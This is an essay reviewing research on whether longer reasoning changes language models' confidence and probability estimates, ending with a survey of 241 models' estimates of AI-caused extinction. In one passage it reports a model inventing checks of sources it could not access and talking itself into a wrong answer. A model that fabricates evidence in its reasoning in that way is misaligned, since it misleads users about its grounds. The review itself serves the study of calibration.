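Some conjunction errors may come from misreading, as when people take "bank teller" in the Linda problem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Linguists call a meaning that is suggested but not literally stated an implicature. Similarly, people usually take "some students passed" to mean that not all did, and "tea or coffee" to mean not both.

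Language models tend to drop such implicatures when they reason more. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models what a speaker meant by sentences such as "Some boys play", and varied only how much the models reasoned before answering. With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models interpreted the word "some", the word "or", or both more literally. Qwen3-32B became 51 percentage points less likely to infer "not all" from "some", and GPT-5 was 21 points less likely to do so at high effort than at minimal effort. Four of the open models moved the other way, as did DeepSeek-V4 on "some" in a separate test. Claude models moved in different directions depending on the format of the question.

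The findings concern "some" and "or", so extending them to "and" is a guess. If "and" follows the same pattern, reasoning should help a model treat "bank teller" as including feminist bank tellers, and "human extinction" as including extinction by any particular route, so it would make fewer conjunction errors that come from misreading. A literal reading would not prevent self-inflation, though, because a model can interpret "a storm and a famine and a war" correctly and still give each step far too high a probability.

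In principle, a model could raise its estimate because it interprets the question differently, without changing its opinion about the world. Suppose a question asks for the chance of "a pandemic or a nuclear war", and the model thinks each has a 50% chance, independently of the other. The answer is 50% if "or" excludes both happening and 75% if it doesn't. The difference almost disappears for rare events. If each has a 1% chance, the answers are 1.98% and 1.99%. So a more literal, inclusive reading of "or" could not explain a large rise in a very small probability.

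Kou and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" from "some" 36% of the time. This rose to 52% after 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1% by the end. Several other models showed a similar rise and fall, although Qwen3-32B showed only the fall. Testing Qwen3-8B with only a little reasoning would therefore have suggested that reasoning makes the inference more common, even though full reasoning almost eliminated it. If estimates of catastrophe behave in the same way, researchers will need to test several lengths of reasoning to learn whether long reasoning raises or lowers them.

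## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons

Some developers let users cap the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning, so researchers can ask a model the same question at many reasoning lengths. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using caps from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The model overstated confidence more when allowed to reason, which is the clearest experimental support for the worry that reasoning raises a model's estimates.

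### A rise within a few hundred tokens

Lacombe and colleagues tested how well the model could judge the confidence of human experts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, labels many statements in its reports with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence, depending on the evidence and on how much experts agree. The researchers hid the labels of 300 statements and asked the model to guess them. They numbered the labels from 0 to 3, so a model that answers "high" when the experts wrote "medium" overstates confidence by one step. They ran a similar test on cancer hazards, using an international agency's classifications of substances and other exposures, which range from "probably not carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic to humans".

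Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the experts' confidence in the climate statements by 6% on average without reasoning, and by 21.3% with reasoning capped at 384 tokens. On cancer hazards, the overstatement rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

Lacombe and colleagues don't explain what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of the full range from 0 to 3, the rise on climate is a little under half a step. If they are percentages of the experts' average label, and that average is about 1.5, the rise is about a quarter of a step. So the effect of reasoning was roughly equivalent to raising the model's label by one step on a quarter to a half of the statements.

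Both increases came within a few hundred tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. They are therefore better evidence of what happens when a model goes from no reasoning to a little than of what happens when it reasons for pages. Accuracy also changed unevenly. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with caps of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. On cancer hazards, it dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and was 62.2% at the maximum.

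The cancer result is more relevant to catastrophes, because a model that overstates the evidence there is more certain than experts that something is dangerous. But the agency grades the evidence that something can cause cancer, and the risk can be small even when that evidence is strong. Similarly, a model could become too sure that solar storms can damage transformers without raising its probability that a solar storm will end humanity.

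The study tested only one model across the full range of caps, and the results for other models don't suggest that reasoning models overstate more in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, overstated the climate labels by 0.07 of a step on average, compared with 0.23 for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, which does not. The two models differ in many other ways, so the lower figure may not be due to reasoning.

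### Estimates of real quantities

A larger study found no consistent effect. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models 400 questions about population statistics at low, medium and high effort. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions included what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness and what percentage of Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each question, the model gave a best estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

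The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. This is severe overconfidence, but long reasoning can't be the main cause, because two models that did no reasoning were about as overconfident.

Across all nine models, higher effort had no statistically significant effect on the size of the errors or the share of ranges that contained the truth. It did make the ranges wider relative to the estimates, so if anything the models became less sure. But an average over models can hide differences between them. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%.

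In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked six models for 178 similar statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models answered each question with a probability distribution, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. According to Hobor and colleagues, changing the reasoning effort made little difference in that study too. The two studies are not fully independent, since both drew questions from the same US health survey and the same jobs website.

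A model can be overconfident without exaggerating risks. On the health questions from the US survey, the models were too sure of their answers and underestimated how many people have common health conditions. Their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models default to low numbers when they are unsure about health statistics. If a model did the same with an unfamiliar catastrophe, it would understate the danger.

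The results for rare conditions are less clear. When the true figure was below 20%, the models' estimates beat a fixed guess of 50% in 97.5% of cases. But any estimate below 50% would beat that guess, so a model could have estimated 30% for a condition whose true figure was 1% and still beaten it. The researchers also report these results for all effort levels together, so the results don't show whether reasoning moved the estimates up or down.

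The two studies also found opposite effects from web search. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate labels from 45.0% to 88.3%, perhaps because the reports are online with each label printed beside its statement. It made estimates worse overall in a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, perhaps because most of their statistics can't be looked up directly. When nobody has published the answer, as with the probability of extinction, reading more may be no more reliable than reasoning for longer.

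### When the model chooses the length

In other studies, the models decided how much to write, and the researchers compared long chains of reasoning with short ones. These studies tend to find the opposite of what Lacombe and colleagues found. Zeng and colleagues found that longer chains on difficult science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

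Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found a similar pattern on puzzles with many solutions. The models had to list every solution, such as every class timetable without clashes, and then rate their confidence in the list from 0 to 100. Confidence tended to be lower after longer reasoning. Lower confidence was warranted, because even in its reasoning mode, the small open model Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the valid timetables, and its confidence differed from the share it had found by 77 percentage points on average.

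Hard questions can cause both long chains of reasoning and low confidence. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on an easy question and ends up 90% confident, then writes 10,000 tokens on a hard question and ends up 60% confident. If someone had stopped the model after 1,000 tokens on the hard question, it might have been only 50% confident. The extra 9,000 tokens would then have raised its confidence by ten percentage points, even though comparing the two chains would suggest that writing more lowers it.

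The same problem would affect a study of catastrophes. A model might write more about disasters to which it already assigns a high probability, perhaps because it can generate more ways for them to happen. Long reasoning chains would then correlate with high probabilities even if the reasoning had no effect on the final number.

Researchers can't reliably adjust for difficulty by using the length of a chain as a measure of it. Hu and colleagues report that models often write far too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. The link between length and confidence may also vary by model. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between changes in length and changes in confidence. The researchers suppressed or inserted certain phrases in models' reasoning. Suppressing them made the chains considerably shorter,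 but average confidence was nearly the same across chains of different lengths.

One of the tests by Guan and colleagues came closer to controlling how long models reasoned. They interrupted models after a fixed number of rounds of reflection by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, then recorded the answer. With more rounds, the models found more solutions and became less confident. Problem difficulty is less likely to explain this result, unless the problems that kept a model reflecting for many rounds were also harder.

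Falling confidence in this test could correspond to a rising probability of catastrophe. A model that keeps finding timetables it had missed has reason to doubt that its list is complete. A model that keeps finding new ways for a solar storm to end humanity has the same reason for doubt, and may assign more probability to ways it hasn't thought of.

Limiting how long a model reasons can distort the comparison, because a model with too few tokens may fail to answer. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek-Reasoner had 2,000 tokens at low effort and often used them all before giving an estimate, so 89% of its responses were unusable. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%. At medium effort, it gave usable answers to most questions, and its median error was 25.7%. The few questions it answered at low effort were probably the easy ones, so the fourfold difference in error may not mean that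 longer reasoning made it less accurate.

### Questions that have no settled answer

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) reports that a result can reverse depending on whether the reasoning length is assigned or chosen by the model. Bogdan preregistered the main test, fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data. Seven models answered 45 questions under five instructions, which ranged from replying in a single line to reasoning in about 15 steps or without any limit. Each model answered every question five times under each instruction, giving 7,875 responses in total.

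For 31 of the questions, most of them forecasts of events with no close precedent, Bogdan counted "cannot be determined" as the correct answer. The other 14 were arithmetic problems and simple questions about chance, with definite answers. Models chose "cannot be determined" 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, 66.5% when they reasoned in up to three steps, and 64.4% when they reasoned in about 15. Most of the drop came with the first few steps, much as the climate result appeared within a few hundred tokens. After allowing for differences between models and between questions, Bogdan estimated the loss of accuracy at 17.3 percentage points (95% range 7.7 to 25.5). On the questions with definite answers, reasoning lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

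Bogdan then repeated the analysis using the number of steps each model actually wrote, and found that more steps were associated with more correct answers on the unanswerable questions. The assigned instruction is better evidence of cause and effect because it was set before the model wrote anything, whereas the number of steps depended partly on how the attempt was going. When Bogdan used only the differences in step count that came from the instructions, more steps were again associated with fewer correct answers.

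The loss was not universal:

| Models | Effect of instructed reasoning on the unanswerable questions, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Three Qwen2.5 models | Clear loss of accuracy |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probable loss, but not conclusive for either model alone |
| Mistral 7B | Inconclusive |
| Phi-3.5 | Gain |

The overall result was also less certain in a stricter analysis that allowed the effect of reasoning to vary by question. That analysis gave a 93.5% probability that reasoning did more harm on the unanswerable questions, just below the 95% Bogdan had required for the main test.

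Accuracy in this experiment measures how readily models commit to an answer. One of Bogdan's sample questions asks whether governments will release sunlight-reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere on a planetary scale before 2040. The answer scored as correct is "cannot be determined", so a model that reasons for a while and answers "no" counts as wrong, although a careful forecaster might well say that "no" is more likely. A model that moves from "cannot be determined" to "no" has become more committed, but its implied probability of the event has probably fallen. The 17.3-point loss therefore supports the idea that reasoning can make models too ready to take a position, but doesn't show that they lean towards dramatic outcomes.

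Bogdan didn't test models trained to reason at length, so how they would behave is uncertain. Results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that such training may itself make models less willing to abstain. On two sets of factual questions, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 declined to answer 2,492 times, while two reasoning models of the same size declined 76 and 63 times and were barely more accurate. However, this compares different models rather than the same model reasoning for longer.

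Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) also assigned reasoning lengths, but their test is much weaker than their paper's title, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggests. They argue that long reasoning makes a model overconfident because the model commits to its first idea. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with instructions to use no, light, medium or heavy reasoning. Contrary to what they predicted for long reasoning, the model's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy.

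The figures are also inconsistent with each other. Hiremath and Hiremath say that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every level, which is impossible with a calibration error of 0.015. The calibration error must be at least as large as that excess, because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out in the excess but not in the error. The study provides little evidence in either direction, given this inconsistency and the fact that fewer than half of its 1,368 requests produced a valid response.

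### Asking for an explanation

Another way to vary reasoning is to ask for an explanation along with a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability they associate with 11 expressions such as "unlikely", "possible" and "almost certain". In one version of the question, the models gave only a whole number from 0 to 100, while in the other they also explained it in three or four sentences. The researchers compared the answers with those of people in 20 earlier studies.

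Models gave higher numbers than people did for both "unlikely" and "likely", and explaining their answers did not remove this bias. Explaining usually made each model's answers more consistent across attempts, but not more accurate. However, in 13 of the 19 models, it narrowed the gap between how much the model overrated negative words such as "unlikely" and positive ones such as "likely".

Explanations occasionally caused new mistakes. When GPT-5.4 nano had to explain what "impossible" means, it sometimes answered 50%, and in one response it reversed the scale and answered 90%. Petridis and colleagues asked each model about each word only ten times, so a few confused responses can change an average a lot. When models estimate the probability of a remote catastrophe, one such response could outweigh thousands of sensible ones. A researcher who averaged the answers without reading the explanations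 might mistake that confusion for a model talking itself into a higher probability.

The models differed most from people on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. As with "plausible" in the solar-storm example, a model that calls a disaster "possible" and later turns the word into a number may give a probability that is far too high. The experiment doesn't show that models do this, because it tested the words on their own.

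It is also a weak test of whether reasoning changes an answer, because the instructions asked for the number first and the reason second. If models followed that order, they wrote the number before any of the explanation. Some of the models may have reasoned privately beforehand, but they could have done so in both versions.

### How the results compare

Longer reasoning was associated with higher judgments in one study, lower confidence in two others, and little consistent change in several more. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things and some let the model choose how long to reason. None measured models' estimates of the probability of a remote catastrophe, although the survey of extinction estimates did vary reasoning effort. Most also used scales that could not have recorded a rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000.

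| Study | How the amount of reasoning varied | What the researchers measured | Change with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | Assigned cap on tokens | Estimates of experts' confidence | Higher within a few hundred tokens |
| Hobor and colleagues | Assigned effort | Estimates of statistics, with 95% ranges | No consistent change in accuracy or coverage; wider ranges |
| Renda and colleagues | Assigned effort | Estimates of statistics, as distributions | Little change |
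| Zeng and colleagues | Chosen by the model | Confidence in an answer | Lower |
| Guan and colleagues | Chosen by the model; also stopped after set rounds | Confidence in a list of solutions | Lower |
| *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* | Chosen by the model, with some phrases suppressed or inserted | Confidence in an answer | No consistent change |
| Bogdan | Assigned instruction | Share of "cannot be determined" answers | Lower overall, with exceptions |
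| Hiremath and Hiremath | Assigned instruction | Calibration error | Lower from light to heavy, but the figures conflict |
| Petridis and colleagues | With or without a requested explanation | Numbers given to probability words | Usually more consistent; upward bias remained |

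## Tracing belief through a chain of thought

Most studies of reasoning length compare final answers, so they can show that an estimate changed but not which part of the chain changed it. Other researchers have tracked a model's apparent belief from step to step, or edited a chain and recorded how the answer changed. Their results suggest that the content of a chain matters more than its length, and that reasoning could lower a small probability as well as raise it.

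### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues tested six models for belief entrenchment, the tendency to update further in the direction a reasoner already leaned. The models thought step by step about questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and about opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. They also reasoned step by step about whether to accept papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, given each paper's abstract and reviews.

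A separate judge model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then read each chain and gave a probability for one of the two possible answers after every step. He and colleagues fitted a straight line to these readings:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε,

where ε is whatever the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. The martingale property implies that both the slope and the intercept β₀ are zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to move up relative to low ones.

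| Questions | Average over six models and three system prompts | GPT-4o, no system prompt | DeepSeek R1, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| ChangeMyView opinions | 0.103 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | 0.073 | 0.068 |

Of the 54 scores for chains of thought, 51 were positive. Each score describes a single reasoning step, so even small scores can compound. If the same line applied at every step, five steps at the average forecasting score of 0.037 would produce a slope of about 0.2, since 1.037⁵ is about 1.2.

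Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate worked better, as none of the scores differed significantly from zero when two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, was the least prone to entrenchment overall. But one model isn't enough to show that the training was the reason, and He and colleagues say they have not studied such models systematically.

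More entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts. When models used a chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. The link remained after He and colleagues allowed for differences between models, prompts and kinds of question, and they conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. That may be right, but they compared whole set-ups, so something else, such as a poor grasp of the questions, could have caused both the entrenchment and the poor forecasts. They acknowledge that they did not show the link for paper acceptance.

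A bigger difficulty is that the score measures the judge's own estimate after reading the chain, not the model's. The judge was instructed to give probabilities "according to your assessment as an independent third-party observer", so a model could write an account of disaster that sways the judge while its own final number stays low. Two people and three other models gave readings that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. This shows that different readers respond to a chain in similar ways, but not that their readings match the number the model would have given.

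Random error in the readings probably doesn't explain the positive scores. When the judge's first reading is too high by chance, the next one tends to be lower, and vice versa, which produces a negative slope.

### What entrenchment does to a small probability

Suppose that, over a whole chain, a model has a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of −0.08:

| Probability before | Predicted change | Probability after |
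|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 − 0.08 = +0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 − 0.08 = 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06 | 0.04 |

Probabilities above 0.4 rise and those below it fall. A model like this one would lower its probabilities for unlikely disasters as it reasons, so strong entrenchment is not evidence that a model inflates its own estimates of catastrophe, and may even counteract such inflation.

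If a model tended to raise its own probabilities as it reasoned, this would show up in the intercept, β₀. When the starting probability is near zero, the slope contributes almost nothing, so the predicted change is close to β₀. If a model raised every probability by five percentage points, its intercept would be 0.05 and its slope would be zero, so it would get a perfect Martingale Score despite inflating every risk. He and colleagues include an intercept in their regression but don't report its value in their text or tables, so their scores don't show whether the models' estimates for unlikely events went up or down.

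Even from a published intercept, researchers could learn little about remote catastrophes, because the line mostly reflects more ordinary probabilities and may not hold near zero. In the example above, a probability of 0.01 would fall to −0.068, which is impossible. An intercept of only +0.001 would raise 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000, but nobody would notice an intercept that small in a study of election forecasts. Researchers would need questions whose starting probabilities are tiny.

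*From Drift to Coherence* comes closer to measuring self-inflation than the Martingale Score, which compares high and low beliefs across many questions. Kim and colleagues took probabilities directly from the model they were testing, so they needed no judge. Because they also averaged over many runs of the same question, the early drift in Llama-3.1-8B's repeated answers violates the martingale property. Self-inflation would also make the average drift on a single question.

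Kim and colleagues also suppressed most of the drift by showing the model, before it began its sequence, five answers it had given to the same question in separate runs. They suggest that these answers give the model a rough summary of its own uncertainty. They caution that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove that the property holds.

A researcher could apply the same approach to a catastrophe by starting many chains about one disaster, interrupting each at several points to ask for a probability, and averaging the answers at each point. A steady rise would mean either that the first estimates were too low or that elaboration had inflated the later ones. Showing the model several of its own quick estimates first might make the average more stable, although nobody has tried this with tiny probabilities.

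### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) describe chains of thought in which a model seemed to convince itself. They gave 14 reasoning models factual questions to answer from memory at different reasoning lengths, and told most of the models to answer only when sure.

One question was about a researcher's recognition by AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", then wrote about checking the man's CV and about a list of fellows on the association's website, though it had access to neither. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model fabricated these details, which built on one another until it wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005". The answer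 was wrong.

As in the solar-storm example, the model received no new information, and its own additions took the place of evidence. But here the model became more confident in an answer rather than assigning a higher probability to a disaster. A few striking chains of thought also can't show how often this happens.

In a broader measurement, Zhao and colleagues recorded how far into the chain the wrong final answer first appears. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They take this as a sign of confirmation bias, in which a model settles on an answer early and then defends it.

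However, the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long. If a low-effort chain has 100 tokens, the wrong answer appears after about 46 of them. In a high-effort chain of 800 tokens, it appears later, after about 138. The text after the answer appears grows most, from 54 tokens to 662. The wrong answers also recurred more often in the longer chains, often alongside invented details, so much of the extra text may have defended them. Some of it may equally have been real checking that failed.

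The extra reasoning mainly changed whether a model answered at all, and the direction of the change varied by model. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors at higher reasoning effort were on questions it had previously declined. But Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output made fewer errors when they reasoned more, mostly because they declined more questions.

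Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can achieve. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could infer from anything else. If A is the correct answer, R is the model's final response and p̂ is the trained model, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; p̂),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The response can't contain more information about the birthday than training left in the model. If training left none, no amount of reasoning can justify greater confidence.

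For a solar storm, the limit applies most clearly to questions that reasoning can't settle, such as how often storms far larger than any on record occur. If a model grows more confident about those without consulting a source, its reasoning has gone wrong. In one of the paper's tests, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its errors when it had a search tool. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased errors.

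### How an answer becomes hard to abandon

A model can become almost certain to repeat an answer simply because it has already written it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 200 visual mathematics problems. After each answer, the model was asked to reason further and answer again, with everything it had written still in view. After one round, it assigned a probability close to 100% to the tokens of its answer, although it was not becoming more accurate.

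They call the cause implicit answer conditioning. As a chain converges on a conclusion, the final answer, right or wrong, becomes easy to predict from the chain. In ordinary single chains, too, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

To test this, they deleted every mention of the final answer from the model's reasoning and measured the probability of that answer again. They scored how well these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

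| Reasoning in view | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.498 |
| Full chain | 0.141 |
| Chain with mentions of the answer deleted | 0.475 |
| Chain with the same number of random tokens deleted | 0.210 |

On 3,900 questions that required general knowledge about an image, removing the answer restored nearly all of the lost score, while removing other text did little. Removing the answer recovered much less on the mathematics problems, perhaps because it also damaged the working.

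The model's assessment of its own answers did not show the same near-certainty. When Welch and colleagues asked it whether an answer was correct, the probability of "yes" did not rise systematically with reasoning, and neither did agreement between independent attempts. A chain of thought can therefore make an answer hard to change without raising the model's stated confidence in it.

If the same thing happens with probabilities, the first number in a chain matters. A model that writes "1 in 10 million" early and repeats it would probably finish with that figure, and further storytelling might not change it. If the model instead wrote "1 in 100,000" halfway through, it would be just as likely to keep that higher figure. This kind of conditioning preserves whatever number the model has reached, so it can't by itself explain why a number rises.

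### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath propose a formal model of how a chain commits itself. The reasoner first draws an initial hypothesis h₀ in response to the question q. It then writes each token of reasoning R_t from the distribution

P(R_t | q, h₀, R₁, …, R_{t−1}),

so the hypothesis influences everything that follows. Finally it gives an answer and a confidence based on the whole text. They assume that the chance of writing something that supports h₀ never falls as the chain grows, and that confidence increases with the share of supporting text. It follows that average confidence can't fall as the chain gets longer, while the chance of being right stays where the initial hypothesis left it.

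The theory's conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. A model violates them if it notices an obstacle partway through its reasoning and revises its answer, and Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models sometimes do this. Their results also fit the theory badly. The theory implies that reasoning leaves accuracy unchanged, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most. The theory also suggests that overconfidence should be worst with the most reasoning, but average confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.25 at that level, compared with 0.49 with no reasoning, and calibration error was lowest there too. These figures are inconsistent and come from 47 questions, so they can't refute the theory, but they don't support it either.

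Hiremath and Hiremath cite one result as direct evidence of lock-in: the model gave the same wrong answer to a logic puzzle, with full confidence, both without reasoning and with a little. But those were separate runs, so they show that the model tended to make this mistake each time it started afresh, not that it became stuck within one chain of thought.

### Whether the disaster or the ordinary course comes first

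If the lock-in model is right, the direction of any change in probability depends on the starting idea. A chain that starts from "the storm ends humanity" would gather support for extinction. But most remote disasters look implausible at first glance, so most chains might start from "life goes on as usual", gather support for survival, and lower the probability.

A few chains that begin with the disaster could still account for most of the average. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 1%. In nine chains out of ten it commits to the ordinary course and ends at 0.2%, and in the tenth it commits to the disaster and ends at 20%. The mean is 0.18% + 2% = 2.18%, more than double the starting estimate, but the median is 0.2%, a fifth of it, so a study needs to report both.

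The invented solar-storm chain shows why it may be too simple to assume a single starting hypothesis. The chain starts with the ordinary course of events and turns to the disaster when the model writes a question about how it would happen. If Koehler's account of explanation applies to models, that question could make a model treat the disaster as true even after giving it a low probability. The user's question also names the disaster before the model has written anything.

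None of these studies recorded which idea came first in chains of thought about a catastrophe. Researchers could classify the opening sentences of many chains to find out, or write the opening sentence themselves and let the model continue.

### Content and length

In a study of models' choices, *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence partway through a chain of thought. Their test, ProtectionBench, has 285 questions in which a person or animal faces little risk while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a camera has fallen into ankle-deep seawater where a healthy girl is playing, and a robot must choose which to attend to first. Four human raters always chose the object. Nine models, tested with little or no thinking, chose the person or animal in 7% to 79% of their responses.

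The researchers took chains that four open models had written, cut them off partway and added one sentence before letting the model continue. The sentence was a neutral remark, a rule that protecting people or animals comes before property, or a reminder that the subject faced little risk while the object faced immediate damage. All three had the same number of tokens. The table gives the share of continuations in which the model chose the person or animal:

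| Model | Neutral remark | Protection rule | Factual reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.7% | 60.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0% | 58.2% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 57.3% | 85.7% | 52.2% |
| dots3-note-prev | 18.0% | 56.0% | 14.0% |

The rule raised the share by 19 to 38 percentage points. The factual reminder made the models only 0.7 to 5.2 points more likely to choose the object. In the two smallest models, the reminder slightly raised the rates of both choices because fewer answers were undecided. Since the sentences were equally long, only their content can explain the difference.

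In a second test, Li and colleagues found places where the models had written such a rule unprompted, and replaced it with a neutral sentence of the same length. The three Qwen models then chose the person or animal 10 to 15 points less often, while rewording the rule without changing its meaning had no such effect. The result for dots3-note-prev was inconclusive. The Qwen results are good evidence that a sentence a model writes while reasoning can change its final answer.

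More thinking did not have the same effect as the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the person or animal in 31% of responses with thinking off and in 2.5% at its highest setting. Qwen3.5-27B went from 47% without thinking to 28% with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to invoke the rule but also to compare the two risks, and in most models the comparison seems to have had more influence.

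Longer reasoning led to more protection in eight scenes that the researchers had selected for their high rates of subject-first choices. Qwen3.5-27B chose the person or animal 66% of the time after a full chain, but 28% to 38% of the time when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 64 to 256 tokens. The direction of the length effect therefore varied with the scenes and the method, but the inserted rule shifted choices in the same direction in all four models.

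ProtectionBench measures choices, and a model can change its choice by following a rule about priorities without changing its view of the risks. On the eight selected scenes, Qwen3.5-27B with thinking correctly said every time that the person or animal faced less risk, but still chose to protect them first in 58% of conversations. A model deciding about a catastrophe might likewise act on a principle such as "human survival comes first" without raising its estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

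Studies of reasoning length, including the one in which Lacombe and colleagues found the rise within a few hundred tokens, may disagree because their chains differed in content. Suppose each detail of how a disaster could happen raises a model's base-10 log-odds by 0.1, and each obstacle lowers them by 0.1. A chain with equal numbers of each leaves the estimate unchanged however long it is. With fifteen details and five obstacles, the log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by ten. Doubling the length with the same mix multiplies them by a hundred, and reversing the mix at that length divides them by a hundred. In this example, length only magnifies the chain's existing balance, so more reasoning effort could raise one model's estimates and lower another's.

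Researchers could measure those effects by editing chains about catastrophes as Li and colleagues edited theirs. They would take one of the model's chains, replace a vivid detail with a neutral sentence of equal length, and ask for the probability again. Doing the same with a sentence about an obstacle to the catastrophe would show whether both kinds of sentence affect the probability equally. They would also need to delete any probabilities stated earlier in the chain, because the model might otherwise repeat the last one.

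## What 241 models say about extinction at different reasoning levels

No known study has edited chains of thought about a catastrophe in this way. The most direct evidence is from Kauk, who asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparable, and repeated the question at every reasoning setting each model offers. More reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates, but it raised the upper ends of the ranges they gave.

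### How the survey worked

Kauk used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, to query models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at each setting. Kauk sent all 3,330 requests on 6 November 2026, at a total cost of about $35.

Kauk sorted the reasoning settings into seven levels, from no reasoning to maximum effort. Of the 241 models, 168 answered at two or more levels, so Kauk could compare each of those models' answers across levels.

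The question, taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, was the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Models had to give their best estimate first, then a range, then the most likely cause from a list of four, and finally an explanation of up to 150 words, so the explanation couldn't influence the estimate. With reasoning switched off, a model had to state its number almost at once, which makes its answer a good baseline.

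Kauk averaged the five answers at each setting and fitted the statistical model

logit(μ) = **x**β + *u* + *v*,

where μ is the expected answer and logit(μ) is its log-odds. The list **x** contains the reasoning level along with the model's price, release date and other features, and β contains their effects. The terms *u* and *v* allow each developer and each model to have its own usual level. Each effect can be expressed as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds differ between two settings.

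### Agreement on about 10%

At default settings, the models' median probability was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question disagreed far more, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the researchers' survey, also report the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. It included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions:

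| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 241 models | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | The same | 5% |
| 661 other AI researchers | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
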